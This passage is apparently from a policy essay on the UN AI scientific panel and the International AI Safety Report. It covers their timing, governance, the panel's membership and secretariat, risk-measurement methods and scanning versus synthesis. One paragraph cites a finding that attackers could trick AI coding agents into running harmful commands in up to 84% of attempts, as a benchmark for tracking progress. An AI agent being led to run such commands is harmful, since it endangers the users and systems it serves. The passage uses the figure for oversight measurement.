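The two reports could at least be better spaced. The International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its report in July. The panel plans its next one for a UN meeting in May 2027. If the International AI Safety Report keeps to February, readers will get two reports within three months and then wait nine months for the next. The panel's date depends on a diplomatic meeting, so moving the International AI Safety Report to the autumn would be easier.

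### Advice for the UN panel

Three weeks before the panel's July report, Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that too much of either can damage the other.

Oweke had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel, which richer countries opposed. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that didn't say how the panel should set its rules. The panel's members had to invent their procedures while writing their first report, mostly in online meetings.

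Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to Oweke. Under the Oxford plan, they couldn't have joined the drafting committee. They shouldn't draft passages about their own employers, even though they are too few to outvote the other 36 members and may know things the others don't.

Oweke also describes UN agencies competing for money and for control of AI policy. Governments preferred to draw on several agencies for the panel's secretariat rather than hand it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. But the head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. The United Nations says the secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work.

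Oweke advises being open about procedures, including diverse views, and setting rigorous methods for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts. The July report has no chapter on how members chose their evidence or who checked the drafts. Bengio and colleagues do describe their review process, and the UN panel could copy that description almost unchanged.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University had a different concern in September 2025. In the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, she asks how anyone will know whether AI policy is working unless the panel measures risk the same way each year. She describes four methods the UN already uses:

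- The UN assesses a risk for the whole world, as with climate change.
- It assesses countries one at a time, as with food shortages, where reaching a set level of hunger can trigger help.
- Countries assess themselves and report to the UN, as with nuclear safety.
- The UN collects the data and leaves countries to analyse them.

Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to begin with a global assessment and advised adding national ones later, perhaps using data from observatories at the OECD and UNESCO. National reports would show differences between countries that a global summary hides. They would also vary in quality, and their incident counts would partly reflect how thoroughly each country had looked for incidents.

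Her suggestion that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk is doubtful. It may be true of risks from faulty AI tutors or biased hiring software, but criminals abroad can use AI to attack a hospital that doesn't use it. The UN panel thinks poorer countries are especially exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to cope with it.

Her main point is right, and the July report falls short because the panel gave no ratings that it could repeat in 2027. The panel could still pick ten of its figures and update them every year. For instance, it reported that attackers could trick widely used AI coding agents into running harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts. A result of 40% on the same test next year would be a sign of progress, provided the testers had also tried new tricks.

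### Synthesis instead of another scan

Participants at the London workshop in February 2024 suggested that the UN might do better to synthesise other people's scans than to run its own. The Royal Society summary gives two possible sources, the World Economic Forum's report on global risks and the study commissioned at the 2023 summit, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel now does some of this synthesis. The summary also suggests an inventory of tools for testing AI and making it safer, which would help regulators who don't know what is available.

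Synthesis is cheap, and it gives small countries access to work they couldn't afford to repeat. But according to the same summary, the UN could end up "collating existing insights rather than leadership and agenda setting". Combining scans also helps less when they miss the same issues. Three scans that each catch 60% of the important issues would together miss only about 6% if their misses were independent, but 40% if all three teams read the same English-language papers and missed the same issues. An inventory of what each team searched and left out would show which case is closer to the truth.

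The workshop's other question was how a new scan would differ from the work of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. That group has already narrowed 38 potential risks to ten priorities, and a new UN scan might produce a similar list. Another panel of experts listing broad risks would add very little. The OECD also supplies much of the material that others synthesise, including its incident monitor and the scenarios for 2030.

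A new UN scan could search in languages and places that the OECD's experts rarely cover. Pouget and colleagues describe the OECD as a group of 38 generally wealthy, Western-aligned countries, with limited ways of including others. The UN scan could look for specific early signs, such as a clinic in Eritrea whose staff have stopped trusting its translation software. It could also take on subjects that neither of the two yearly reports covers.

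The panel could use the results without the General Assembly changing its mandate, because Resolution 79/325 already lets members consult outside experts informally and publish a brief whenever they think it necessary. A small scanning team, perhaps at a university, could send them a few pages every three months, and the panel could decide which signals deserved a proper assessment.
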